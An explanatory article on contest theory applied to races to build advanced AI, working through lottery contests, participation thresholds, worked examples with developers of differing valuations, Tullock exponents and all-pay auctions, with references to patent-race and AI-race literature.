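# Who takes part in a winner-take-all race to build advanced AI: contest models with developers who value being first differently

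## Development races as contests

A development race is a competition to finish a new technology first. Drug companies race for patents, states raced for the atomic bomb, and AI companies and governments may now be racing for AI that can do almost all the work people do. Several developers could enter such a race. Being first is worth more to some of them than to others, and working faster costs more. Which of them race, and how fast does the whole race go?

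Economists study questions of this kind with the theory of contests, a part of game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a contest, people spend resources to get something that only one of them can have, and the losers do not get their spending back. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives lawsuits, wars, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games as examples. Contests differ from trade because the parties fight over who will own a thing instead of exchanging things they already own.

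### The parts of a contest

In a race to build advanced AI, the *prize* is whatever the winner gets and the other developers do not, such as a year as the only seller of a new kind of AI system. The race is *winner-take-all* if coming second brings nothing, as when a company finishes its invention a day after a rival has patented it. Real races may be less extreme. The EA Forum's reference page *AI race* defines a technology race as one where the first team gets all or most of the benefits.

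It is an open question whether AI development is a winner-take-all race. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that it may be, because of the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up enormously. A state that reached this stage a few months before its rivals could be many technological generations ahead by the time they reached it. Gaps of months or years have happened before. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. But the argument works only if the leader advances faster than its ideas spread to others, and Shulman and Armstrong note that the Soviet test of 1949 owed a good deal to espionage.

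*Effort* is what a developer spends before anyone knows who has won, for example on salaries and computing time. In a development race, effort takes the form of *speed*, the rate of attempts or investment that a developer chooses. A developer that chooses a higher speed can expect to finish earlier but pays more. The *total speed* is the sum of all developers' speeds. In the basic race, the expected time until someone wins is one divided by the total speed.

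A developer's *valuation of being first* is how much better off it is if it wins than if it loses, measured in units of the cost of speed. If A and B each have a valuation of 100 and C has a valuation of 40, A and B would each pay for up to 100 units of speed to turn a certain loss into a certain win, and C would pay for up to 40. The valuation differs from the profit of winning. A company that would earn a fortune by winning, but nearly as much by coming second, has a low valuation.

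The *contest success function* is the rule that determines each developer's chance of winning from all the developers' efforts. In the simplest rule, the *lottery contest*, each developer's chance equals its share of the total effort. If A's effort is 30 and B's is 20, A has a 60 percent chance of winning.

A *best response* is the choice that leaves a developer best off, given what the others do. Suppose only A and B are racing, and A's expected gain is its chance of winning times 100, minus its speed. If B runs at 4, A does best at 16. If B runs at 25, A does best at 25. If B runs at 81, A does best at 9, and if B runs at 100, A does best not to run. So a faster rival can make a developer speed up or slow down, depending on how fast the rival already is. Corchón points out the same pattern in a two-party election contest and notes that it rules out some standard tools for analysing games.

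A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. A and B are in equilibrium when each chooses a speed of 25. Each then wins half the time and has an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. If A changed its speed to 30 or 20 while B stayed at 25, A's expected gain would fall by about half a unit.

### Why a developer may stay out

C also wants the prize, but when A and B each run at 25, C's best response is a speed of zero. A speed of 1 would give C a 1 in 51 chance of winning, which is worth 40/51, or about 0.78, to C but costs 1. A speed of 10 would give it a 1 in 6 chance, which is worth about 6.7 but costs 10. Any speed above zero leaves C worse off on average than doing nothing.

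C can be just as skilled as A and B and still stay out, because A and B have pushed the total speed so high that an extra unit of speed would add very little to its chance of winning. If C's valuation were 60, a single unit would be worth about 1.18 and C would join. The valuation a developer must exceed to join is its participation threshold, which depends on what the others do. Without B, for example, C would race. In that equilibrium A runs at about 20 and C at about 8, and C wins two times in seven. The total speed is then about 29 instead of 50, so the expected wait for the technology is 1.75 times as long. Who takes part and how fast the race goes therefore have to be worked out together.

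A developer may also stay out of the race because other work offers a better return. Corchón describes a model, dating back to the economist Anne Krueger in 1974, in which people choose between entering a contest and doing productive work. They keep entering until both options offer the same return. If everyone values the prize at 100 and productive work returns 4, five people enter the lottery contest and the rest do productive work. More would enter if the prize were larger or productive work returned less.

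Differences in valuation also determine who would be glad to see the contest abolished. Identical contestants would all prefer to settle it by chance. If A and B tossed a coin for the prize, each would have an expected gain of 50, compared with 25 from the race. But Corchón shows that when one of two contestants values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival, the one that values the prize more prefers the contest. A against C alone is just past that point, since A's expected gain is 51 from the race and 50 from a coin toss.

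### Political favours and patents

One origin of contest theory is the economist Gordon Tullock's work on how much people will spend to win a political favour, such as a monopoly. Economists call this rent-seeking, because the spending decides who gets the wealth without creating any. In Tullock's 1980 model, each contestant's effort is raised to an exponent, and the chance of winning is one's share of the resulting total. With an exponent of 0, effort makes no difference. With an exponent of 1, the model is the lottery contest, in which the waste can be very large. Two identical contestants together spend half of what the prize is worth to each of them, and ten spend nine tenths of it. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) works out the equilibrium for any number of contestants who may value the prize differently, as AI developers may value being first.

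The other origin is the patent race. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) describes the policy question as whether racing firms do more or less research than would be best for society. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled a race in which each of several identical firms pays a sum at the start and finishes at a random date. A larger payment raises a firm's chance of succeeding at any given moment, and the first firm to finish gets the whole prize. Loury found that each firm invests less when there are more firms, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also invests more than would be best for society.

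Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Each firm then invests more when it has more rivals. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can make research faster than is best for society, and that a monopolist may find it worthwhile to act before potential competitors to keep its monopoly.

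The patent race and the political contest share a formula for the chance of winning. If finishing dates are random in the way Loury assumed, a firm's chance of eventually winning a patent race is its own success rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates. The lottery contest has the same formula, with spending in place of success rates. Corchón credits Baye and Hoppe (2003) with finding conditions under which patent races lead to Tullock's rule.

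The share formula is therefore better justified in development races than in some other contests. It implies that if C drops out, the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's stays the same. Corchón calls this debatable and gives a league of three football teams as a counterexample. When all three play, Team 1 and Team 2 each win the league half the time, because Team 1 sometimes loses badly to Team 3. If Team 3 leaves, Team 1 always wins. In Loury's race, a firm's departure can't change the ratio between the others' chances, because each firm's finishing date is independent of the others'. Among real AI developers it could, for instance if C's departure freed engineers whom only A could hire.

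The early patent models have two limits that matter here. The firms in Loury's model are identical, so one can work out how many enter but not which ones. Each firm also decides only once. For this reason, Reinganum (1982) classed the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz as static, and argued that a reasonable model must let firms adjust their spending as the uncertainty resolves.

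### The first models of an AI race

Shulman and Armstrong announced a "simple game-theoretic model" of an AI arms race in their 2011 abstract. In the model, the risk of an accidental catastrophe depends on the number of competitors, the randomness of development times, how much speed a competitor gains by taking risks, and how strongly competitors prefer that the first AI be safe. They also predicted informally that the powers with the most optimistic or most cavalier view of the risk would be in front.

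Two years later, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a full model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster, and disaster is more likely the fewer precautions the winner took. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" for the gap between 1 and the payoff when another team succeeds, which is the same kind of gap as the valuation of being first.

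Their race differs from a contest in two ways, however. Teams compete by giving up safety instead of spending money, and no team can stay out, since the number of teams is fixed in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also give all teams the same enmity, and they mention letting it differ between teams as a possible refinement but do not pursue it.

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, appear to have been the first to model the AI race as a contest in which teams must invest to compete and the losers don't recover their investment. They concluded that only the most competitive teams would take part, and that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large. Their paper applied the question of who takes part to AI nearly four decades after Tullock's model. Economists have since published more models, including several in 2026.

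### Prisoner's dilemmas and ordinary auctions

People who write about AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Papenhausen, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), gives a nuclear example. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from the other, for a net gain of 1. If both build, both lose 1. Each country should therefore build whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

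A and B face a temptation similar to the one in a prisoner's dilemma. If both held their speed to 5, each would have an expected gain of 45 instead of 25. But either one could then raise its own expected gain to about 60 by increasing its speed to about 17 while the other stayed at 5. A prisoner's dilemma has only two players, neither can leave, and one move is always best, so it can't be used to study who takes part or how fast they go. In a contest, any number of developers can each choose any speed, and the best speed for each depends on the others' speeds and may be zero.

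Papenhausen objects to the comparison for a different reason, the danger of the technology. Suppose that whoever builds a superintelligent AI may lose control of it, which would be a disaster for both sides. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is small, but if the risk is large enough, a side that expects its rival to pause does best to pause too, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10 percent risk.

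Some AI executives have spoken as if they were on the far side of that line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Remarks at a conference don't bind either company, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

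In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. C could bid up to 40 against A and B, lose, and keep its money, so it has no reason to stay out. In a contest, C would pay for its speed whether it won or lost, which Amann and Leininger (1996) call unconditional commitment. They discuss it in connection with the all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins, and they note that economists have used such models for both lobbying and patent competition. In the lottery contest, even the fastest developer can lose, so a slower one always has some chance of winning. C still stays out when that chance costs more than it is worth.

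## Choosing a speed and deciding whether to race

A developer can usually decide how hard to try, for example by running more experiments, but not when it will succeed. The simplest model of a race with this feature has an exact solution. If we know how much each developer values being first, we can calculate who takes part, how fast each of them goes and how long the breakthrough will take on average.

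### A race of random attempts

Before the race starts, each developer chooses a speed x and pays 1 for each unit of it. It then makes attempts at random times, averaging x attempts per unit of time. These attempts follow a Poisson process, which means that in any very short interval, the chance of an attempt is x times the interval's length, regardless of what has happened so far. Every attempt succeeds, so the first developer to make one gets the prize and the race ends. If only one in ten attempts succeeded for every developer, the race would take ten times as long on average, but each developer's chance of winning at given speeds would be the same.

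No developer gets any money back, and winning late is worth as much as winning early. The developers know each other's valuations and choose their speeds at the same time.

A developer's chance of winning depends on the chance that the race is still open at time t, meaning that nobody has made an attempt yet. A developer with speed x has made no attempt by then with probability e^(−xt). The developers' attempts are independent, so the probability that nobody has made one is the product of these terms, e^(−Xt), where X is the total speed. A developer with speed x wins in the short moment dt after t if the race is still open and the developer makes an attempt in that moment, which has probability x · e^(−Xt) · dt. Adding this up over all moments gives the developer's chance of winning, x/X. Adding up e^(−Xt) · dt in the same way gives the expected wait, 1/X.

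Suppose speed is measured in attempts per century. At a total speed of 50, the expected wait is two years. If every developer doubled its speed, the expected wait would halve, spending would double, and each developer's chance of winning would stay the same.

The race is therefore a lottery contest. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, prove the equivalence more generally. Most of what economists know about contestants with unequal valuations comes from work on lobbying, and the equivalence means that this work also applies to racing developers.

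The share formula depends on how finishing times are distributed. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) notes that other distributions lead to other rules for who wins. For example, if a developer's speed fixed its finishing date almost exactly, the fastest developer would nearly always win.

The race also assumes that a developer controls its rate of attempts but not their dates. Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Timing Games*, study equally placed traders who control both. An opportunity worth 1 appears at a random moment within a fixed period, the traders learn of it only afterward, and the first order to arrive after it wins. Each order costs c. Mazorra and colleagues show that sending orders at random times with a constant average rate can't be an equilibrium. When the period has length 1 and every moment is equally likely, a trader who has just sent an order should not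 send another within the next c units of time, because the chance that the opportunity appears in that gap is worth less than the order costs. Random sending at a constant rate would sometimes produce two orders that close together.

Research lies between the two cases. An AI company can schedule its training runs but can't know in advance which one will succeed. The constant rate is a fair description as long as the uncertainty about which run will succeed is much larger than the uncertainty about when the runs will take place.

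### The participation threshold

If a developer with valuation v runs at speed x, its expected gain compared with not racing is

v · x/X − x.

Would a little more speed be worth the cost? Let p be the developer's current chance of winning. A small extra amount of speed raises that chance by (1 − p)/X per unit. The factor 1 − p is there because some of the new attempts only come ahead of attempts that the developer would have made and won with anyway. One unit of speed costs 1, so adding speed pays as long as

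v(1 − p)/X > 1.

For a developer that isn't running, p is zero and the condition is v > X. The first bit of speed adds 1/X per unit to its chance of winning, which is worth v/X. As the developer speeds up, both p and X rise, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. If the first bit isn't worth adding, no larger amount is either. So a developer stays out exactly when its valuation is no higher than the total speed of the others. This is why C, with a valuation of 40, stayed out when A and B ran at a total of 50.

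A developer that takes part keeps adding speed until the last bit only just pays for itself, which happens when v(1 − p) = X. Its chance of winning is then

p = 1 − X/v.

This is above zero only if v is above X. So in equilibrium, the total speed of the race is the participation threshold for every developer. Those with valuations above it race, and the rest stay out.

The rest follows from the chance of winning. The developer's speed is its share of the total, X(1 − X/v). It can expect to win v · p, which works out as v − X. After paying for its speed, it has an expected gain of

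(v − X)²/v.

Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) solve the same contest in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*. They list the equivalent of v − X as the equilibrium payoff, but that figure is the expected winnings before subtracting costs.

The total speed itself comes from the fact that the chances of winning must add up to 1. If k developers take part, adding up their chances gives k − X · (sum of 1/v) = 1, where the sum runs over the participants. Therefore

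X = (k − 1) / (sum of 1/v over the participants).

A developer's valuation here can be high because it has a lot to gain from winning or because it can buy speed cheaply. Stein lets contestants differ in both ability and how they value the prize. Díaz-García and colleagues give each player a separate value and unit cost, and find that only the ratio of the two determines who takes part and how much each player bids. A company that would gain 200 by winning and pays 2 per unit of speed therefore races exactly like one that would gain 100 and pays 1. An AI company with cheap computing power can look like one that badly wants to be first if it is judged by its speed alone.

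### Finding the participants

The formula for total speed requires knowing who takes part, but who takes part depends on the total speed. We can find both by listing the developers from the highest valuation to the lowest and calculating the total speed as if only the top two were racing. If the third developer's valuation is above that speed, we add that developer and recalculate. We continue until the next valuation is no higher than the current total speed.

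Five new developers, D, E, F, G and H, have valuations of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. With only D and E racing, the total speed is 1/(1/100 + 1/80), or 44.4. F's valuation of 60 is higher than that, so F joins, and the total becomes 2/(1/100 + 1/80 + 1/60), or about 51.1. G's valuation of 40 is lower than the new total, so the procedure stops with three participants. D wins about 49 percent of the time, E 36 percent and F 15 percent.

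The procedure never has to remove a developer it has already added. Adding a developer moves the total speed toward that developer's valuation but never all the way. When F joined, the total rose from 44.4 to 51.1, still short of F's valuation of 60. The newcomer's valuation therefore stays above the new total, as do all the valuations higher on the list. Adding G anyway would give a total speed of 46.8 and a chance of winning of minus 17 percent for G, which shows that G doesn't belong in the race.

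Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, prove that the same five developers could not settle into another equilibrium with different participants or a different total speed. The usual way to find an equilibrium is to write down each contestant's best response to every combination of the others' efforts, then look for a set of efforts that are all best responses to one another. This becomes complicated with many unequal contestants.

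Cornes and Hartley start from a total speed, X, and find the contribution a developer would choose if the other developers supplied the rest of X. Only one contribution satisfies this condition, and dividing it by X gives the developer's share. In the basic race this share is 1 − X/v, where v is the developer's valuation, or zero if X is at least v. Cornes and Hartley call this the share function. It is near 1 when the total speed is close to zero and falls in a straight line to zero as the total speed rises to v.

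In equilibrium the shares must add up to 1. For developers D to H, they add up to 2.72 at a total speed of 20, 1.43 at 40, 0.65 at 60 and 0.20 at 80. The sum falls continuously as the total speed rises, so it equals 1 at only one total speed, 51.1. That total determines each developer's share, so there is only one equilibrium. With this method, we solve one equation in one unknown, however many developers there are, instead of a system with one equation per developer.

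Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, and Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, also show, using different methods, that there is only one equilibrium. Fang fully describes it for lobbyists with unequal valuations.

The sums of shares also give a way to test whether a single developer races without solving the whole race. *Bitcoin* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) introduced the test for miners with different costs, but it works equally well for developers with different valuations. The test adds up the percentages by which a developer's valuation falls short of each keener rival's. The developer takes part if the total is below 100 percent and stays out otherwise. G's valuation is 60 percent short of D's, 50 percent short of E's and 33 percent short of F's, a total of 143 percent, so G stays out. F's is 40 percent short of D's and 25 percent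 short of E's, a total of 65 percent, so F races.

The test works because a developer's total shortfall equals the sum of the shares everyone would have if the total speed equaled that developer's valuation. If that sum is below 1, the equilibrium total speed must be lower than the developer's valuation, so the developer takes part.

### A keener leader and a missing leader

Suppose D's valuation rises from 100 to 400, perhaps because D found a way to buy speed at a quarter of the old cost. Or suppose D leaves the race. The outcomes are as follows, with the expected wait in years if speeds are measured in attempts per century.

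| | D at 100 | D at 400 | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | wins 49%, speed 25.0 | wins 83%, speed 55.6 | absent |
| E (80) | wins 36%, speed 18.5 | wins 17%, speed 11.1 | wins 54%, speed 19.9 |
| F (60) | wins 15%, speed 7.6 | stays out | wins 38%, speed 14.2 |
| G (40) | stays out | stays out | wins 8%, speed 2.8 |
| H (20) | stays out | stays out | stays out |
| Total speed | 51.1 | 66.7 | 36.9 |
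| Expected wait | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |

When D values being first more highly, the race gets faster even though it loses a participant. D more than doubles its speed, E slows down, and F leaves. F drops out when D's valuation reaches 240, because F's valuation is then 75 percent below D's and 25 percent below E's, a total shortfall of exactly 100 percent. The number of developers can therefore be a misleading guide to the race's speed.

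When D leaves, G takes its place. The race still has three participants, but their total speed falls by 28 percent. So the number of developers in a race is a poor guide to its pace unless one also knows how much each values being first.

Removing a participant always slows this kind of race, because the participants' shares must add up to 1, and the remaining shares can do so only at a lower total speed. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, where the highest effort always wins, barring the contestant who values winning most can raise total effort, because the others are more evenly matched. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries discovered this "exclusion principle" in 1993, and Fang shows that it does not apply to the lottery contest.

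At least two developers always take part in the basic race, however far apart their valuations are. If nobody raced, any developer could enter and be certain to win while spending almost nothing. If only one raced, it would win at any speed above zero, so it could always save money by halving its speed and would never settle on one. Well before it nearly stopped, a second developer would find it worthwhile to join. This assumes that a late win is worth as much as an early one. A lone developer that wanted the technology soon would have a reason not to keep slowing down.

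Because the developer with the second-highest valuation always takes part, the total speed must be below that valuation. With E's valuation at 80, D can push the total toward 80 but never past it. If D's valuation rose to 4,000, the total speed would be only 78.4, with D running at about 77 and E at about 1.5. Beyond a certain point, raising the leader's valuation barely increases the total speed, because the leader is already almost certain to win. By contrast, raising E's valuation from 80 to 160 while D's stayed at 4,000 would nearly double the total speed.

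A developer responds to a keener rival by speeding up if it is more likely than not to win, and by slowing down if it is more likely than not to lose. Its speed, X(1 − X/v), rises with the total speed X as long as X is less than half of v, and falls after that. Its chance of winning is 1 − X/v, so the turning point comes when that chance is one half.

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, studied two-player contests and found that if the favorite comes to value the prize more, it works harder and the underdog eases off. If the underdog comes to value the prize more, both work harder. The same applies to a race between two developers, where working harder means going faster.

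Matros found that when a player joins a contest with unequal valuations, the contestants together waste more of the prize's value and each existing contestant becomes less likely to win. Each existing contestant's own spending may rise or fall. For example, with only D and E in the race, D runs at 24.7 and E at 19.8. When F joins, D speeds up slightly, to 25.0, while E slows to 18.5.

### How many can stay in the race

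Differences in valuation are what keep developers out. If n developers all have the same valuation v, each wins with chance 1/n, and the total speed is

X = (n − 1)v/n.

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) derives this benchmark for a prize worth 1. The total speed is always below v, so nobody stays out, no matter how many equal developers there are. If each developer values winning at 100, the total speed is 50 with two developers, 66.7 with three, 80 with five and 90 with ten. Each developer slows down as the field grows, from 25 with two developers to 9 with ten, but the total speed rises. Loury's identical firms behaved the same way.

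As the number of developers grows, the gain from taking part shrinks faster than each developer's speed does. For equal developers, the gain is v/n² each, which is 25 with two developers and 1 with ten. Real laboratories also have costs that don't depend on their speed, such as assembling a team. F's expected gain in the original race is 1.3, so a fixed cost of 2 would keep F out, and the total speed would then drop to 44.4. With fixed costs, the number of developers whose valuations are above the threshold is therefore the most participants one should expect.

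Even small differences in valuation can keep a contestant out. Arnosti and Weinberg give the example of a miner with three rivals whose costs are 20 percent lower and five whose costs are 10 percent lower. None of the eight has a large advantage, but the differences add up to 110 percent, so the miner stays out.

In another of their examples, the valuations, converted to the scale used here, are 100, 75, 66.7, 62.5, 60 and so on, approaching 50. Every valuation is more than half of the leader's, yet only seven developers take part, however long the list is. The eighth stays out because its valuation, 56.25, is below the total speed of about 56.8. The top two together win more than two thirds of the time.

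If the valuations fell toward 50 more quickly, as 100, 66.7, 57.1, 53.3 and so on, with the gap between their reciprocals and 1/50 halving at each step, every developer would take part. The total speed would stay below 50, and the leader would win at least half the time. A race with many participants can therefore be more lopsided than a race with few.

A rule from the same work limits how even the race can be. If a developer takes part and values being first x percent less than a rival does, the rival's chance of winning is at least x percent. F takes part in the original race and values being first 40 percent less than D does, so D must win at least 40 percent of the time, whatever the other valuations are. D actually wins 49 percent of the time.

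Several keen developers can also jointly keep everyone else out of the race. Cornes and Hartley work out how many this takes, and the number rises as the other developers' valuations get closer to those of the keen ones. Two developers with valuations of 100 have a total speed of 50, which is enough to keep out anyone with a valuation of 50 or below. Keeping out developers at 80 takes five developers at 100, and keeping out developers at 90 takes ten.

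Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used unequal valuations to explain why, in lobbying, few people actively compete for a political favor and those who do spend little compared with what it is worth. In their model, contenders with low valuations are discouraged from taking part. Arnosti and Weinberg say that one of Hillman and Riley's results is similar to their own theorem on who takes part, but lacks an explicit formula for each participant's share.

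In a 1995 paper by Mark Gradstein, each contestant's cost is random. As the number of potential entrants grows, the fraction that enters shrinks toward zero, though the number that enters can still grow. If costs were evenly spaced between 1 and 2, about 15 of 100 potential entrants would take part, and about 46 of 1,000. A large increase in the number of organizations able to build a technology would then produce a much smaller increase in the number that race to build it.

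D, E and F's race also has the low spending that Hillman and Riley wanted to explain. If the three would gain the same amount of money by winning and differed only in what speed costs them, together they would spend about 61 percent of that amount. Cornes and Hartley prove that in this case m participants together never spend more than (m − 1)/m of the prize, or 67 percent for three participants, and that they reach this limit only if they are identical.

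Inequality in valuations slows a race among developers who all take part, but it can raise the total speed when it also changes who takes part. If D, E and F each had their average valuation of 80, their total speed would be 53.3 instead of 51.1. If all five developers had the overall average of 60, the total speed would be only 48. Starting from that equal case, moving valuation from G and H to D and E raises the total speed to 51.1, even though G and H drop out. The total speed depends mostly on the highest valuations, so the average over everyone who might have raced doesn't predict it well.

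Models that fix the number of racers in advance can't show any of these effects. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) takes the number of AI labs as given and models how hard each one races.

### Signals and subsidized racers

The attempts in a race like this can be actual signals, such as messages posted on a social network. *Efficiency of Adversarial Timeline Competition in Online Social Networks* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2016) models companies that pay the network to post messages. Each new message pushes older ones down the page and eventually out of sight, and each company chooses how often to post. If the page shows ten messages and a company sends a fifth of all messages, it has two of the ten on average. The companies value attention differently, and one malicious player pays for messages only to crowd the others out.

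Xu and colleagues' game is the lottery contest if there is no malicious player and each company's benefit is proportional to its share of the attention. The same participation threshold then applies: a company posts only if the value to it of having all the attention, divided by the price of a message, exceeds the total rate at which everyone posts. The number of companies that post is the k from the procedure above. The companies share the attention, whereas only one developer wins a race, but this makes no difference to contestants who care only about their average gain.

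An outsider may also be able to set valuations. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator that wants one of its subordinates to win a contest against an independent opponent. The coordinator can't tell the subordinates how much to bid, but it can decide how much a win is worth to each of them, as long as it pays out as much as it takes in. An example could be an investor that backs two laboratories and decides how to divide the proceeds.

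Suppose a win is worth 900 to both the investor and the opponent. The investor's two laboratories pay 10 and 3 per unit of speed, and the opponent pays 9. If the investor promises each laboratory the full 900 for a win, dividing the prize by these costs gives the laboratories valuations of 90 and 300, against the opponent's 100. All three race, and the investor's laboratories have a combined 82 percent chance of winning. The investor does best by promising about 1,295 to the high-cost laboratory and about 709 to the low-cost one. This raises its chance of winning to 91 percent, and its expected payments still equal its expected winnings.

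The larger promise goes to the less efficient laboratory. That laboratory speeds up by more than the efficient one slows down, so the total speed rises from about 82 to about 91. The higher total speed also raises the participation threshold. The two laboratories could keep out an opponent with a valuation of up to about 69 with equal promises, and up to about 82 with the best division of the proceeds.

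## How strongly effort decides the winner

In the lottery contest, a developer that spends twice as much as its only rival wins two times in three. The rival's one-in-three chance can be enough to keep it in the race. If the biggest spender nearly always won, fewer developers would find it worth competing, and those that did would behave differently.

### Luck and economies of scale

In Tullock's model, a single exponent, r, sets how much a lead in effort matters. A developer with effort x wins with probability

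x^r / (sum of x^r over all developers).

The higher the exponent, the more *decisive* the contest. If one developer's effort is 30 and its rival's is 20, the first wins 55 percent of the time with an exponent of 0.5, 60 percent with an exponent of 1, 69 percent with 2 and 98 percent with 10. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the contest becomes an all-pay auction as the exponent goes to infinity.

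The exponent can stand for the role of luck in research. In *A General Framework for Studying Contests*, Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019) study contests in which effort and a random level of skill determine each contestant's result, and the best result wins. If the result is effort times skill, and skill follows a particular distribution, each contestant's chance of winning is exactly the one given by Tullock's formula. The exponent is then higher when skill varies less. With an exponent of 1, one of two developers draws at least twice as much skill as the other in two-thirds of races. With an exponent of 10, this happens in about one race in 500.

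The same idea applies to finishing dates. Suppose each developer must do an unknown amount of work, and its finishing time is that amount divided by its speed. Tullock's formula holds if the amount of work follows a Weibull distribution. When the formula's exponent is 1, the standard deviation of the work equals its average, as in the race of random attempts. The standard deviation falls to 52 percent of the average when the exponent is 2, and to 12 percent when it is 10.

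Arnosti and Weinberg interpret the exponent as economies of scale. If large miners get cheaper power and cooling, doubling their computing power less than doubles their costs. With an exponent of 100/99, the second unit of computing power costs 98.6 percent as much as the first. With an exponent of 2, doubling the rate of attempts costs 41 percent more. An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. At 0.5, a developer must spend four times as much to double its rate of attempts.

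When luck and scale both matter, their exponents multiply. If a laboratory must spend four times as much to double its rate of progress, the exponent for scale is 0.5. If the work needed varies by about half its average, the exponent for luck is 2. Their product is 1, so the race is again a lottery contest.

### When the fastest always wins

Suppose the highest speed always wins, and D, E and F value being first at 100, 80 and 60, as before. No set of fixed speeds is an equilibrium. If D ran at 50, E would run at 51, D would go to 52, and so on until E reached 80 and gave up. D would then slow almost to a stop, and E would come back. The developers have to choose their speeds unpredictably, so each would gain a lot from learning the other's speed in advance.

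Baye and colleagues describe the equilibrium when all valuations differ, a result they credit to Hillman and Riley. D picks a speed between 0 and 80, with every speed equally likely. E does the same 80 percent of the time and otherwise stays at zero, while F always stays at zero.

E has no reason to change its behavior, because it breaks even at any speed up to 80. At a speed of x, it beats D with probability x/80. That chance is worth x to E, which equals the cost of the speed. D, at a speed of x, beats E with probability (20 + x)/100. That chance is worth 20 + x to D, so D expects to gain 20 after subtracting the cost. In general, the developer with the highest valuation expects to gain the difference between the top two valuations, and the developer with the second-highest expects to gain nothing.

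F would have to beat both of them. At a speed of 30, it would win 19 percent of the time, which is worth about 11 to F but costs 30. At a speed of 60, it would win 60 percent of the time, which is worth 36 but costs 60. Even with a valuation of 79, F would stay out, because a third developer would now enter only if its valuation exceeded E's, which is 80. In the lottery contest, F's valuation only had to exceed 44.4, the total speed of the other two.

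D's average speed is 40 and E's is 32, so expected total effort is 72. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) gives the general formula for this total, (v₁ + v₂)v₂/(2v₁), where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest valuations. D wins 60 percent of the time, because it always wins when E stays at zero and wins half the time otherwise. Expected total effort is about 40 percent higher than in the lottery contest, while D's expected gain falls from 24 to 20 and E's from 10.5 to zero.

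Exact ties complicate the count of participants. If another developer joined with the same valuation as E, 80, there would be infinitely many equilibria. In some, only one of the tied developers ever runs, and in others both do. Baye and colleagues discovered these equilibria, correcting an earlier claim that only two contestants compete when there is such a tie. Their formulas give an expected total effort between 70.4 and 72, which is highest when only one of the tied developers runs. Siegel (2008), in *Constructing Equilibria in All-Pay Contests with Applications to Competitions with Conditional Investments*, notes that the extra equilibria disappear if the valuations differ even slightly. Real developers are unlikely to tie exactly, so the usual result is two participants.

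Siegel also allows several equal prizes and costs that don't rise in proportion to effort. There is then one more participant than there are prizes, provided that everyone further down the list is weaker at every level of effort. If an AI market had room for two equally profitable winners, three developers would race. A company could violate this condition if it were cheap to run at low speed but expensive at high speed, perhaps because it has a small team and no data centers of its own.

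### Between a lottery and an auction

The table shows how much luck it takes to keep F in the race. It gives the outcome for all five developers, who value being first at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20.

| Exponent | Who takes part | D's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | D, E, F, G, H | 30% | 26.5 |
| 1 | D, E, F | 49% | 51.1 |
| 1.1 | D, E | 56% | 48.8 |
| 1.5 | D, E | 58% | 65.6 |
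| 1.69 | D, E | 59% | 73.2 |
| All-pay auction | D, E (at random speeds) | 60% | 72 |

When the exponent is below 1, every developer races, because the first tiny amount of effort raises the chance of winning so steeply that it is worthwhile however low the developer's valuation. With an exponent of 0.5, H, whose valuation is 20, wins 8 percent of the time. The lottery contest's participation threshold therefore requires an exponent of at least 1, unless developers also have fixed costs.

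F's expected gain in the lottery contest, where the exponent is 1, was only 1.3, so it drops out when the exponent reaches about 1.09. Total effort then falls slightly before rising again as D and E compete harder.

For two developers, there is a simple condition for an equilibrium without randomizing. A developer with valuation v and chance p of winning would spend r · v · p(1 − p) and could expect to win v · p. It can break even only if r(1 − p) is at most 1. For E, 1 − p is D's chance of winning, which equals 1/(1 + (v₂/v₁)^r). The condition is therefore

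r ≤ 1 + (v₂/v₁)^r.

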